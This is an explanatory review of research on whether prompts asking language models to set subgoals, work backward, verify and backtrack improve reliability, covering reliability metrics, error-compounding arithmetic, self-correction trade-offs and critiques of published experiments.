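# Do prompts that ask a language model to set subgoals, check its work and backtrack make its output more reliable?

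## What these prompts say and what "reliable" means

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, continuing from a prompt supplied by a user. Most prompts state a task and leave the method open. Some also tell the model how to approach the task, for example by splitting the problem, working back from the goal, checking each result, or returning to an earlier step when a path fails. A cognitive-behaviour prompt tells a model to carry out named reasoning behaviours like these before it answers. The name is unrelated to cognitive behavioural therapy. People write such prompts because they expect them to produce more reliable output than a bare statement of the task would. Testing this requires carefully defined terms, because researchers obtain the same behaviours in quite different ways and "reliable" can mean at least five different properties.

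### The four behaviours

The behaviours have their roots in an old account of how people solve problems. From the 1950s on, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, as Yao, Yu and colleagues recount in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023). Each branch of the tree is an operation that changes a partial solution, and rules of thumb suggest which branch to try. Anyone searching in this way needs intermediate points to aim for, a way to start from the goal end, a test of whether a point is any good, and a way to retreat from a bad one:

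- Subgoal decomposition splits a problem into smaller problems and solves them in turn ("To solve this, we first need to...").
- Backward chaining starts from the goal and asks what must hold before the solver can reach it, until the chain meets known facts ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...").
- Verification checks a result already in hand against the conditions of the problem ("Let's verify this result by...").
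- Backtracking abandons a failed line of reasoning and resumes from an earlier step ("This approach won't work because...").

The sample phrases come from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which made this set of four behaviours standard in work on language models. Gandhi and colleagues chose the four because each is easy to recognise in a model's text and differs from reasoning that runs straight from question to answer. They did not present the list as complete, and suggested two other candidates, making analogies and identifying what one already knows.

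Other researchers soon adopted the set. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, used it as their fixed, human-made standard for comparing models, and *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) applied it to models that reason by writing code. The choice of these four skills is still a convention. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) cites Gandhi and colleagues for a list of four that has enumeration (considering several cases) in place of backward chaining, and *Chain of Mindset* (2026) presents the original four alongside a taxonomy of 28 cognitive elements by Kargupta and colleagues.

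The behaviours also overlap more than their names suggest. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes backward chaining as decomposing a goal into its prerequisites, which makes it one way of setting subgoals. Counting behaviours therefore requires rules, and Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) give useful ones in *Apriel-Reasoner*. Under their rules, a step counts as verification only while it tests a result, and the change of direction after a failed test counts as backtracking. An intermediate calculation counts as a subgoal only if the text announces it as a target beforehand.

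Under those rules, backward chaining made up about 1 per cent of the steps their trained model wrote on competition mathematics. The code-interpreter study found it in at least 96 per cent of one model's responses. These figures do not conflict, because the first is a share of steps and the second a share of whole responses, and the tasks also differ. But a count of "backward chaining" means little without the rule used to identify it.

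### Three prompts for one puzzle

In the Game of 24 a player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to make 24. Yao and colleagues use the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. A plain prompt states the task and the answer format and nothing else:

> Use 4, 9, 10 and 13, each exactly once, with +, −, × and ÷, to make 24. Write the equation on the last line.

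A chain-of-thought prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning without naming particular behaviours:

> Use 4, 9, 10 and 13, each exactly once, with +, −, × and ÷, to make 24. Think step by step, then write the equation on the last line.

A cognitive-behaviour prompt names them:

> Use 4, 9, 10 and 13, each exactly once, with +, −, × and ÷, to make 24. Start from 24 and ask which two numbers would produce it. Make reaching each of those numbers a subgoal. Check every result against the target and the numbers you have left. If a path fails, say so, go back to your last choice and try another. Write the equation on the last line.

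A chain-of-thought prompt can also give examples instead of instructions. Yao and colleagues showed the model five solved games, each with its three intermediate equations.

If the long prompt beats the plain one, the gain may come from the named behaviours or simply from the model writing out some reasoning. Only a comparison with the middle prompt, the chain-of-thought one, can separate these explanations. Even then, the long prompt has a further advantage, because "start from 24 and ask which two numbers would produce it" describes a behaviour but also gives a hint about this puzzle.

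The text that a model writes between the question and its final answer is its reasoning trace. Here is an invented trace in which all four behaviours appear:

| Text of the trace | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 24 is 8 × 3, so an 8 from two of the numbers and a 3 from the other two would do. | Backward chaining |
| First I will make the 3, then the 8. | Subgoal decomposition |
| 13 − 10 = 3, which leaves 4 and 9. | None (forward calculation) |
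| 4 + 9 = 13, 9 − 4 = 5, 4 × 9 = 36, 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. None of these is 8. | Verification |
| So 8 × 3 fails. Back to the start, with all four numbers free, and try 6 × 4. | Backtracking |
| 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 9 and 13, and 13 − 9 = 4. | None (forward calculation) |
| Check: (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 6 × 4 = 24, and each number appears once. | Verification |

A trace reading only "10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24" ends in the same equation but contains none of the four behaviours, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model carried them out. The behaviours don't guarantee a correct answer either. When Gandhi and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve similar number puzzles with specified behaviours, it produced the behaviours consistently but got the right answer only some of the time.

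### Instruction, program and training

The simplest way to get a behaviour is to ask for it in one prompt and take the single response. Cognitive-behaviour prompts in the strict sense work this way, as does Kramer and Baumann's "cognitive prompting", which lists stages for the model to go through, such as goal clarification, decomposition and integration.

A model may not do what a prompt asks. Chen and colleagues told a range of reasoning models (models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace without being asked) to begin their reasoning with a given sentence. On 198 graduate-level science questions, only two of the models did so more than half the time, and those two only barely. The models complied no more often when the sentence was a promise to verify the question before solving it. The test only measured whether exact wording appeared at the start of the trace,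 so a model could fail it and still check its work. Even so, studies of prompts for reasoning models should look at whether the traces changed as well as at the scores.

A second way is to write a program that calls the model many times and manages the search itself. The Tree of Thoughts program prompts the model for possible next equations, then uses separate calls to have it rate each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", keeps the best five and repeats. On 100 hard Games of 24 in May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4 per cent with a chain-of-thought prompt and 74 per cent inside this program. Part of that gap comes from making more attempts, since taking the best of 100 chain-of-thought attempts gave 49 per cent. The rest comes from the search, in which ordinary code stores the positions, drops the bad ones and, in the crossword version, returns to the parent position when a branch looks hopeless.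 A prompt instruction to "go back if you fail" does not provide this bookkeeping.

Some designs fall between a single prompt and a full search program. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) gave models four "tools", including one for examining the answer and one for backtracking. Each tool is a further call to the same model with its own prompt. The model's output determines when a tool is called, and the result is added to the main trace. They argue that operations can interfere with each other in one long prompt, whereas a separate call handles one operation at a time, with only the text that operation needs.

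The remaining way is training, which changes the model so that the behaviours appear unprompted. Training can build on instruction: Gandhi and colleagues collected the traces that Claude wrote under their prompts and fine-tuned (further trained) smaller models on them. Success with training or a search program shows that the behaviours can be useful, but it is weak evidence that a prompt will produce them, or produce them well.

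### Five senses of "reliable"

Most experiments report mean accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt. This measure leaves out much that users care about.

One part of reliability is whether a second run would give the same answer. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 science questions 100 times. With their standard prompt, the model was right in a majority of runs on about 47 per cent of the questions, but in all 100 runs on only about 30 per cent.

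Stability under rewording is a separate matter. A model is prompt-sensitive if its results change when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but the task does not. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure stability as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can miss large changes on individual questions. When Meincke and colleagues replaced "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", GPT-4o's success rate rose by about 60 percentage points on some questions and fell by about as much on others. These changes cancelled out over the whole set, and the average success rates did not differ significantly.

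A reader who relies on the reasoning as well as the answer will also want valid intermediate steps. If the trace above had given 9 ÷ 4 as 2.5, the final equation would still be correct, and a marker who looked only at the last line would miss the error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents (models that act through software tools) and recommends measuring the whole course of a task.

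Finally, a reliable system declines to answer, or at least signals doubt, when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues split this into calibration (for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time) and discrimination (confidence is higher on successes than on failures).

### Two prompts that change places

One prompt can be better than another on one of these properties and worse on a different one. In a made-up example, prompt A answers the same 70 of 100 questions correctly on every run and fails the other 30 every time. Prompt B has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and its runs are independent of one another.

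| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of a right answer in both of 2 runs | 70% | 64% |
| Chance of a right answer in all 25 of 25 runs | 70% | 0.4% |
| Chance that most of 25 runs are right | 70% | over 99.9% |
| Outcome consistency (Rabanser and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.36 |

B has the higher mean, but A is more likely to give two or more correct runs in a row. The 0.4 per cent is 0.8 to the power of 25. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this kind of measure as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With c successes in n recorded runs, the estimate for one task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten runs give 28/45, or 62 per cent, for k = 2. A different measure, pass@k, is the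 chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so B's variability raises its pass@k but lowers its pass^k.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all questions, where p is the success rate on each question. The value for a question is 1 if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if it gets it right half the time. A scores 1 partly because it always fails on 30 questions, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It also records only whether each answer is right, so a model that gave a different wrong answer every time would still score 1.

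Which prompt is better depends on the use. Someone who can run B 25 times and take the most common answer will be right nearly always. Voting doesn't help A, because it fails on the same 30 questions every time, but a user who has learned which questions those are can have the model decline them and never see an error. That isn't possible with B, which fails one time in five on every question. A stated confidence of 80 per cent would be perfectly calibrated for B but would not show which runs had gone wrong.

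Real prompts fall somewhere between A and B, and the mean does not reveal where. A prompt that always solves 80 questions and never solves the other 20 has the same mean as B, and a pass^25 of 80 per cent instead of 0.4. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out what this does to the uncertainty of a measured average. For M questions with N independent runs each, the variance of the mean is

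(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M,

where ρ is the true success rate on a question, E is the average over questions and τ² is the variance of ρ between questions. The formula treats the questions as a random sample from some wider population. For B the questions do not differ, so τ² is zero, and going from 1 run to 25 cuts the standard error of its mean from 4 percentage points to 0.8. For A all the variance lies between questions, and the standard error stays at about 4.6 points however often anyone repeats the test. Only more questions would reduce it.

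## Why writing out subgoals, checks and retreats could help

Each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes depends on everything already written, including mistakes. If an early line gives 7 × 8 as 54, every later line that uses the product starts from 54. Most of the theoretical arguments for asking a model to set subgoals, check its work and backtrack are about how such mistakes spread and what might stop them.

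### How mistakes add up

Suppose that a solution takes n steps, that each step is right with probability s, and that errors are independent and never corrected. The whole solution is then right with probability sⁿ. For 20 steps at 95 per cent each, that is about 36 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to half. This length is ln 0.5 / ln s, where s is the accuracy per step, or about 14 steps at 95 per cent accuracy and 69 at 99 per cent. A prompt that made each step slightly more accurate could therefore help a good deal on long problems.

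Splitting a task into subgoals can make each step more reliable, but it also adds steps. If a model gets a step right 90 per cent of the time, splitting that step in two helps only if the model gets each half right more than about 95 per cent of the time (the square root of 0.9). If the pieces are no easier than the original step, splitting it makes the result less reliable.

Errors are not independent, since earlier ones can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied dictionary, and rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were still affected. Telling models to verify their own answers did not fully remove the effect. Qwen3 reasoning models did not show it,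 possibly because the record left out their reasoning traces from earlier turns. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports a similar effect within a single answer. Models predicted the last digit of a result better after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, although the last digit does not depend on the others.

The formula can also underestimate success when errors are dependent. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95 per cent, so the formula predicts that it will complete 36 per cent of 20-step problems, but it completes 56 per cent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tokens in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They cite studies suggesting that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens really depend on distant context, and argue that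 errors on those tokens cause most of the lasting damage. Success would then fall with length much more slowly than sⁿ, and might level off. Their argument synthesises other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

So sⁿ is a poor forecast for any particular model. It is more useful for identifying what a prompt could change: the accuracy of each step, the number of steps, and whether the model repairs its errors.

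### When a check pays

Repair has a cost, because a model that reviews its work can also talk itself out of a right answer. Five quantities decide the outcome:

- p, the accuracy of the first answer
- d, the share of wrong answers that the check catches
- r, the share of caught errors that the model then repairs
- f, the share of right answers that the check wrongly flags
- b, the share of those false alarms that end in a spoiled answer

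Here is what happens to 1,000 questions when d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.8, for a weaker and a stronger model:

| | First accuracy 50% | First accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 500 | 800 |
| Right but flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Right, flagged and spoiled | 40 | 64 |
| Wrong at first | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong and caught | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong, caught and repaired | 150 | 60 |
| Right at the end | 610 | 796 |

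The same check lifts the weaker model from 50 to 61 per cent and drags the stronger one from 80 down to 79.6. In general the new accuracy is

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr.

The first term represents right answers that stay right after the check, and the second represents wrong answers that the check corrects. Checking raises accuracy when (1 − p)dr is greater than pfb, which for these rates means when the first accuracy is below about 79 per cent.

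Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the product dr the correction rate and fb the corruption rate. A check breaks even when the correction rate is p/(1 − p) times the corruption rate. That multiplier is 3 for a model that is right 75 per cent of the time and 19 for one that is right 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, a check that spoils more than about one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

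In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with a worked solution from a Mistral model in view. The second pass fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but made 114 of its 419 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. Even fixing all 81 would not have made up for the 114 new errors. The second pass was a fresh attempt with outside material, not a self-check, but the same arithmetic applies to self-checks. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) concludes that reasoning models have little to gain from a check and a lot to lose, because they already answer most questions correctly.

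Four rates are more useful than two mainly because how often a model rejects answers does not reliably predict how often it repairs or damages them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models often fail to repair an answer after learning that it is wrong, so a high d does not guarantee a high dr. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review rejected 18 right answers (35 per cent) but changed only 3 of them, so a high f did limited damage.

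The formula also assumes that a model repairs only the errors it catches, but a model told to revise may solve the problem again. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a Claude model that detected 10 per cent of its errors and corrected 29 per cent, which no value of r can produce. In such cases Reitich's two rates are the safer description. There is also no reason to expect the rates to stay fixed as models improve, since the errors a strong model still makes may be the ones it finds hardest to detect.

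A checker other than the model can guarantee that accuracy does not fall. A sound verifier, meaning a program that never accepts a wrong answer, has d = 1. If it also never rejects a right one, the new accuracy is p + (1 − p)r, which is at least p. A prompt that says "check your work" provides no such guarantee.

### Working back from the goal

Backward chaining, which means working backwards from the goal, addresses a different difficulty, the number of paths a solver might try. In a puzzle that needs six steps, with five possible moves at each step and only one path to the goal, a solver working forwards has 5⁶ = 15,625 paths to consider. If each position has only two possible predecessors, a solver working backwards has 2⁶ = 64.

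Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* that forward search wastes effort on moves irrelevant to the goal. Backward search can also waste effort, on positions that are unreachable from the start. They suggest that people avoid some of this waste by working back through goals instead of positions. In the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, for example, a red car has to leave the board. If another car blocks it, moving that car becomes a subgoal, which may in turn require moving a third. Working through subgoals in this way is closer to what a cognitive-behaviour prompt asks for than a full backward search is.

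Forward search has the advantage when more routes lead into the goal than out of the start. If each step offers two moves forwards and five backwards, forward search is the one with 64 paths. In the Game of 24, for example, four numbers allow at most 36 first moves (six pairs, each combined in up to six ways), while infinitely many pairs of numbers produce 24, including 25 − 1 and 48 ÷ 2. Working backwards helps there only if the solver sticks to pairs that the available numbers could plausibly make. It is even harder with a vague goal such as "write a persuasive letter", which doesn't describe a definite end state to work back from.

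Subgoals can also conflict, as in the earlier Game of 24 trace, where making the 3 left no way to make the 8. Solving subgoals separately is safe only when completing one does not interfere with another.

The path counts probably overstate how much backward chaining would help a language model, because they apply to a solver that cannot tell a good move from a bad one. A trained model can usually make a decent guess about the next move, and if the guess is right, the size of the tree hardly matters. Backward chaining should therefore help most on problems where the obvious forward moves are wrong.

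Writing out subgoals may also help by providing things to check. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model splits the goal into smaller goals, each with its own test. A forward search then generates candidate solutions and favours those that pass more of the tests, so a partial solution can be favoured before it is complete. Here too, though, a program manages the search.

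### Going back on the page and in a program

Computer scientists call backtracking depth-first search. The solver follows one branch until it succeeds or fails. After a failure, it returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried option and takes that option. On a finite tree, this always finds a solution if one exists, provided the solver never abandons a good branch or loses track of what it has tried. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a single path through such a tree, with no backtracking. Even imperfect backtracking would improve on this by letting the model return to an earlier choice.

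Backtracking is clumsier when the model has to track it in its own text than when a separate program does. A search program such as Tree of Thoughts goes back by sending the model the earlier position without the failed branch. When a model writes "let me go back", the failed branch stays in the text and still influences everything the model writes next. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this as resetting "semantically" to an earlier state. The model must work out from its own prose where it has returned to and what it has already tried.

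In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured how leaving a failed branch in a reasoning trace affects the model's success rate. They took 80 traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B that had ended in wrong answers, and let the model continue from just after a failed branch, with the branch either kept or deleted. Deleting the last failed branch raised the success rate from 9.7 to 23.8 per cent for R1 and from 16.5 to 27.3 per cent for GPT-oss. Replacing it with a short summary helped a little less. Because every trace came from a failed attempt, the sample leaves out cases where the model backtracked and recovered, so the average harm from a failed branch is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

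The dead ends in Feng and colleagues' study were long passages inside the trace the model was still writing. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models ignored earlier errors, but those errors were short answers in previous turns. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which an outside checker interrupts the model when a calculation fails, deletes everything after the faulty step, and adds a sentence pointing out the error. The faulty step stays, so the model still has the text that the correction refers to.

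How much could a clean return to an earlier state buy? Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each step, keeps the first result to pass, and otherwise retries from the last accepted state. With N steps and up to R attempts at each, the chance of completing every step correctly is at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ,

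where ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt and α is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong.

In the 20-step problem with 95 per cent accuracy per step, the mediocre check from the table (d = 0.6, f = 0.1) passes 87.5 per cent of attempts at each step: 85.5 per cent that are right and 2 per cent that are wrong. It rejects the other 12.5 per cent. About 2.3 per cent of accepted results are therefore wrong. Allowing three attempts per step raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 36 to about 61 per cent. Unlimited attempts would raise it only to 63 per cent, because wrong results that pass the check are never retried. To reach 90 per cent, no more than about one accepted result in 190 could be wrong.

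These figures hold only if each retry starts from the same position with the same chance of success, unaffected by the rejected attempt. A program can arrange that but a single prompt cannot, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that written retries do worse.

### The rival explanation: more text, more computation

The explanations so far assume that the benefit comes from the content of the extra text. A simpler explanation is that a model runs its whole network once for each token, so a longer trace means more computation before the answer, regardless of its content. If this were the full explanation, a prompt to set subgoals and check results would help for the same reason as a prompt to write more text of any kind.

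An early test, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report that the dots gave no benefit in that test, but show that some newer models do gain from them. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 solved 31 per cent of small systems of equations, and 61 per cent when meaningless filler was added between question and answer. On a task that required adding two recalled facts, filler raised the score only from 21 to 24 per cent, and very long filler stopped helping.

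Filler, such as a string of dots, also has a theoretical limit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) argues that filler can't be expected to let a model solve the inherently serial problems that written reasoning can, where each step depends on the previous result. Dots don't give later steps an intermediate result to use as input.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the computation account. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter with longer traces that followed the same plan. For independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were no more accurate on competition mathematics (a difference of −0.5 percentage points). Where longer traces were more accurate, the extra text tended to contain checking and testing, while mere elaboration made no difference. In a separate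 experiment, padding a concise trace with fluent filler barely changed accuracy, while reasoning of similar length raised it by 2 to 25 points.

The two sets of results are compatible because Brauer and colleagues compared filler with no written reasoning, whereas Wang and Reid added filler to traces that already contained the steps. Extra computation may well explain part of the gain over a prompt that makes the model answer at once, but much less of any gain over a chain-of-thought prompt. Wang and Reid say their design cannot show that extra computation has no effect.

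Separating the explanations takes an experiment with matched lengths. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out the general requirements: a control with the same budget but without the relevant content, a condition that adds only computation, and a rule fixed beforehand for what each result would mean. For cognitive-behaviour prompts, the conditions could look like this:

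| Condition | What the model has before it answers |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt with filler | Extra computation only |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, extended to equal length | Computation and ordinary steps |
| Cognitive-behaviour prompt | Computation, steps and the named behaviours |
| Same traces, each check replaced by a restatement of equal length | Computation and steps, with the checking removed |

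If added computation explains the gain, all four conditions should score about the same. If the behaviours matter, the third condition should beat the others, and removing the checks should lower accuracy. The answer may vary by task. In Wang's tests, methods that only added computation did best on search-heavy mathematics, while explicit written plans did best on questions that required a retrieval plan. All four conditions would also need the same answer format and the same access to tools, because differences in either can change scores.

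Researchers cannot match lengths just by picking out longer chain-of-thought traces, because models write more when they have trouble solving a problem. Wang and Reid found that longer traces from one small Qwen3 model were clearly less accurate in their raw samples, but this pattern almost disappeared when they compared traces that followed the same plan on the same question.

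## Complete cognitive-behaviour prompts against plain prompts

Few published experiments come close to that design. Most compare a plain prompt with a long one that names many behaviours at once, and report the difference in accuracy. Often something else changes too, such as the answer format.

### Eight operations in one prompt

The "cognitive prompting" mentioned earlier is an early package of this kind. In *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting*, Kramer and Baumann (2024) adapted eight operations from cognitive psychology to arithmetic. The right-hand column paraphrases the arithmetic prompt as Ebouky and colleagues reprint it.

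| Operation | General meaning | What the arithmetic prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal clarification | Keep the wanted result in view | Restate the problem |
| Decomposition | Break the problem into smaller ones | List the given information |
| Filtering | Pick out the relevant information | Identify what to find |
| Reorganization | Rearrange the data to show its structure | Assign variables to the unknowns |
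| Pattern recognition | Connect the problem to known ones | Define each variable |
| Abstraction | Extract a general principle | Set up equations |
| Generalization | Apply the principle more widely | Solve the equations step by step |
| Integration | Combine the partial solutions | Verify the solution against the given information |

The adaptation turned "decomposition" into listing the given facts, which doesn't split the problem into subgoals. It also has no instruction to work backward from the goal or to abandon a failed attempt. The prompt gives steps for solving word problems with algebra, followed by a check.

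Kramer and Baumann tested three variants. The fixed variant follows a set order of operations that they had tuned in preliminary experiments. In the self-adaptive variant, the model chooses its next operation from the list. The hybrid variant adds summaries of problems that the model has already solved correctly, to serve as worked examples.

They ran each variant three times on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the LLaMA 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Cognitive prompting beat the plain prompt throughout, and the gain was proportionally larger for the smaller models (7 to 9 billion parameters). The hybrid did best, reaching 95 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. Qwen 32B had less room to improve because it already did very well with the plain prompt.

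This is weak evidence that the operations themselves help. Kramer and Baumann did not test a chain-of-thought prompt, so a simple request for step-by-step reasoning might have worked as well. The hybrid's worked examples may also have helped on their own. When LLaMA 70B could choose its operations, its most frequent sequence contained only three of the eight: goal clarification, decomposition and pattern recognition.

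### The same prompt on 50 problems

Ebouky and colleagues later used 50 mathematics problems to compare the fixed version with a plain prompt and with their own "cognitive tools", the separately called operations described earlier. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the model had only the backtracking tool.

| Condition (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
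|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75.8 | 79.6 | 48.9 | 52.8 |
| Single cognitive prompt | 74.0 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 66.0 |
| All cognitive tools | 80.0 | 88.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Backtracking tool only | 80.5 | 82.9 | 57.2 | 78.2 |

The single prompt lowered the scores of two of the four models, although Ebouky and colleagues describe it as reliably matching or beating the plain prompt. Three of the four differences are also too small to interpret. One problem is worth 2 percentage points, so each loss is equivalent to less than one problem, and Qwen 32B's gain is equivalent to just over one.

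Random variation between runs is larger than that. In a related experiment, Ebouky and colleagues ran the plain condition 16 times and report standard errors of 1.1 to 1.8 points for the averages. Multiplying these errors by four (the square root of 16) gives the typical spread of a single run, about 4 to 7 points. They give no error figures for the single prompt or the full set of tools. Seven of those eight scores correspond to a whole number of problems out of 50, so they may well come from single runs.

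Only the 13-point gain for Llama 70B clearly exceeds this noise, and that model's plain score looks oddly low, barely above that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Adding any one of the four tools raised it to between 75 and 80 per cent, even the tool that only supplies solved examples of similar problems. When four quite different additions produce nearly the same gain, I would normally look for something they have in common.

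The answer format is one possible explanation for Llama 70B's gain. The plain prompt printed by Ebouky and colleagues is just the question after the words "Solve the math problem:". The single cognitive prompt and the tools prompt both tell the model to write its result after the word "ANSWER". If the scoring program sometimes failed to find the model's answer in the plain condition, part of the gain would have nothing to do with reasoning.

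### What else came with the tools

The tools raised every model's score, and did so again on MATH500, a larger test of 500 competition-style problems. The four models improved there by 2.0, 7.7, 7.5 and 17.7 points, in the order of the table. It is hard to tell which part of the package produced the gains.

The backtracking tool most closely matches one of the named behaviours. It takes the problem and the reasoning so far, divides the reasoning into steps, finds the first error, identifies the last correct step and proposes a new strategy from there. Used alone, it improved all four models by 3 to 25 points, but it was the best single tool only for Qwen 7B. The best tool for both Llama models was one that analyses the question before solving begins, and the best for Qwen 32B was one that supplies similar solved problems.

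Three other things changed along with the tools. The model could make several calls instead of one, which gave it more computation and more chances to detect a mistake. The system prompt included a promise of $1,000,000 for a correct solution. Most importantly, the model could write and run Python code.

The worked example in Ebouky and colleagues' paper shows why the code matters. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491, which is 21. With the plain prompt, Llama 8B chose the right method but got a remainder wrong (375 instead of 315) and answered 3. With the tools, it first called the question-analysis tool, which recommended factorising the numbers. It then called the code tool, which instead used Python's built-in function for common divisors and printed 21. The answer-checking tool approved this result, but its first test compared the program's output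 with 21, the same answer it was meant to check.

So in this example a calculator fixed an arithmetic slip, and the cognitive tools contributed little. Ebouky and colleagues don't report a condition with the code tool alone, which would show how often that happened. They also don't report a condition that gives the plain prompt the same number of calls and takes the most common answer.

Their best-known result is for GPT-4.1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard competition problems. The score rose from 26.7 per cent (8 problems) with the plain prompt to 43.3 per cent (13 problems) with the tools, close to the 44.6 per cent of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap a good deal, at roughly 14 to 44 per cent for the plain prompt and 27 to 61 per cent for the tools.

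A problem-by-problem comparison of the two conditions is more sensitive but still inconclusive. In the best case, the model with tools solved five problems it had missed without them and lost none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 16. With seven problems gained and two lost, it would occur about one time in five or six. Thirty problems can therefore suggest but not establish an effect of this size, and they certainly can't show that GPT-4.1 with tools equals o1-preview.

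The baseline is also in doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model scored 48.1 per cent on the same examination without cognitive tools. The two scores without tools differ by 21 points, which is more than the 17-point gain that Ebouky and colleagues attribute to the tools.

### How much a format instruction can do

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of format directly on a different task. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, they asked models to work out regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, from examples. In their notation, "(a b + a c)*" covers any sequence made of "ab" and "ac". The model receives strings labelled as inside or outside the set and proposes a pattern, and a program returns strings that the pattern gets wrong.

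They then built up the prompt piece by piece, using the open model GPT-oss-120B and 21 patterns at each of three difficulty levels, with one run per pattern. The table shows the number of patterns solved, calculated from their percentages.

| Added to the bare task | Easiest (of 21) | Middle (of 21) | Hardest (of 21) | Total (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Description of the input | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
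| Output syntax and answer format | 15 | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Both of these | 15 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Both, plus a request for reasoning | 15 | 7 | 7 | 29 |
| Both, plus reasoning and a strategy list | 18 | 8 | 8 | 34 |

The instructions on syntax and format alone raised success from 14.3, 0 and 4.8 per cent to 71.4, 33.3 and 23.8 per cent. They account for 23 of the 30 extra patterns solved with the full prompt. The request for step-by-step reasoning added nothing. The strategy list, which includes instructions to look for repeated blocks and to verify every example before finalising, is the part most like a cognitive-behaviour prompt. With it, the model solved five more patterns, three of them at the easiest level.

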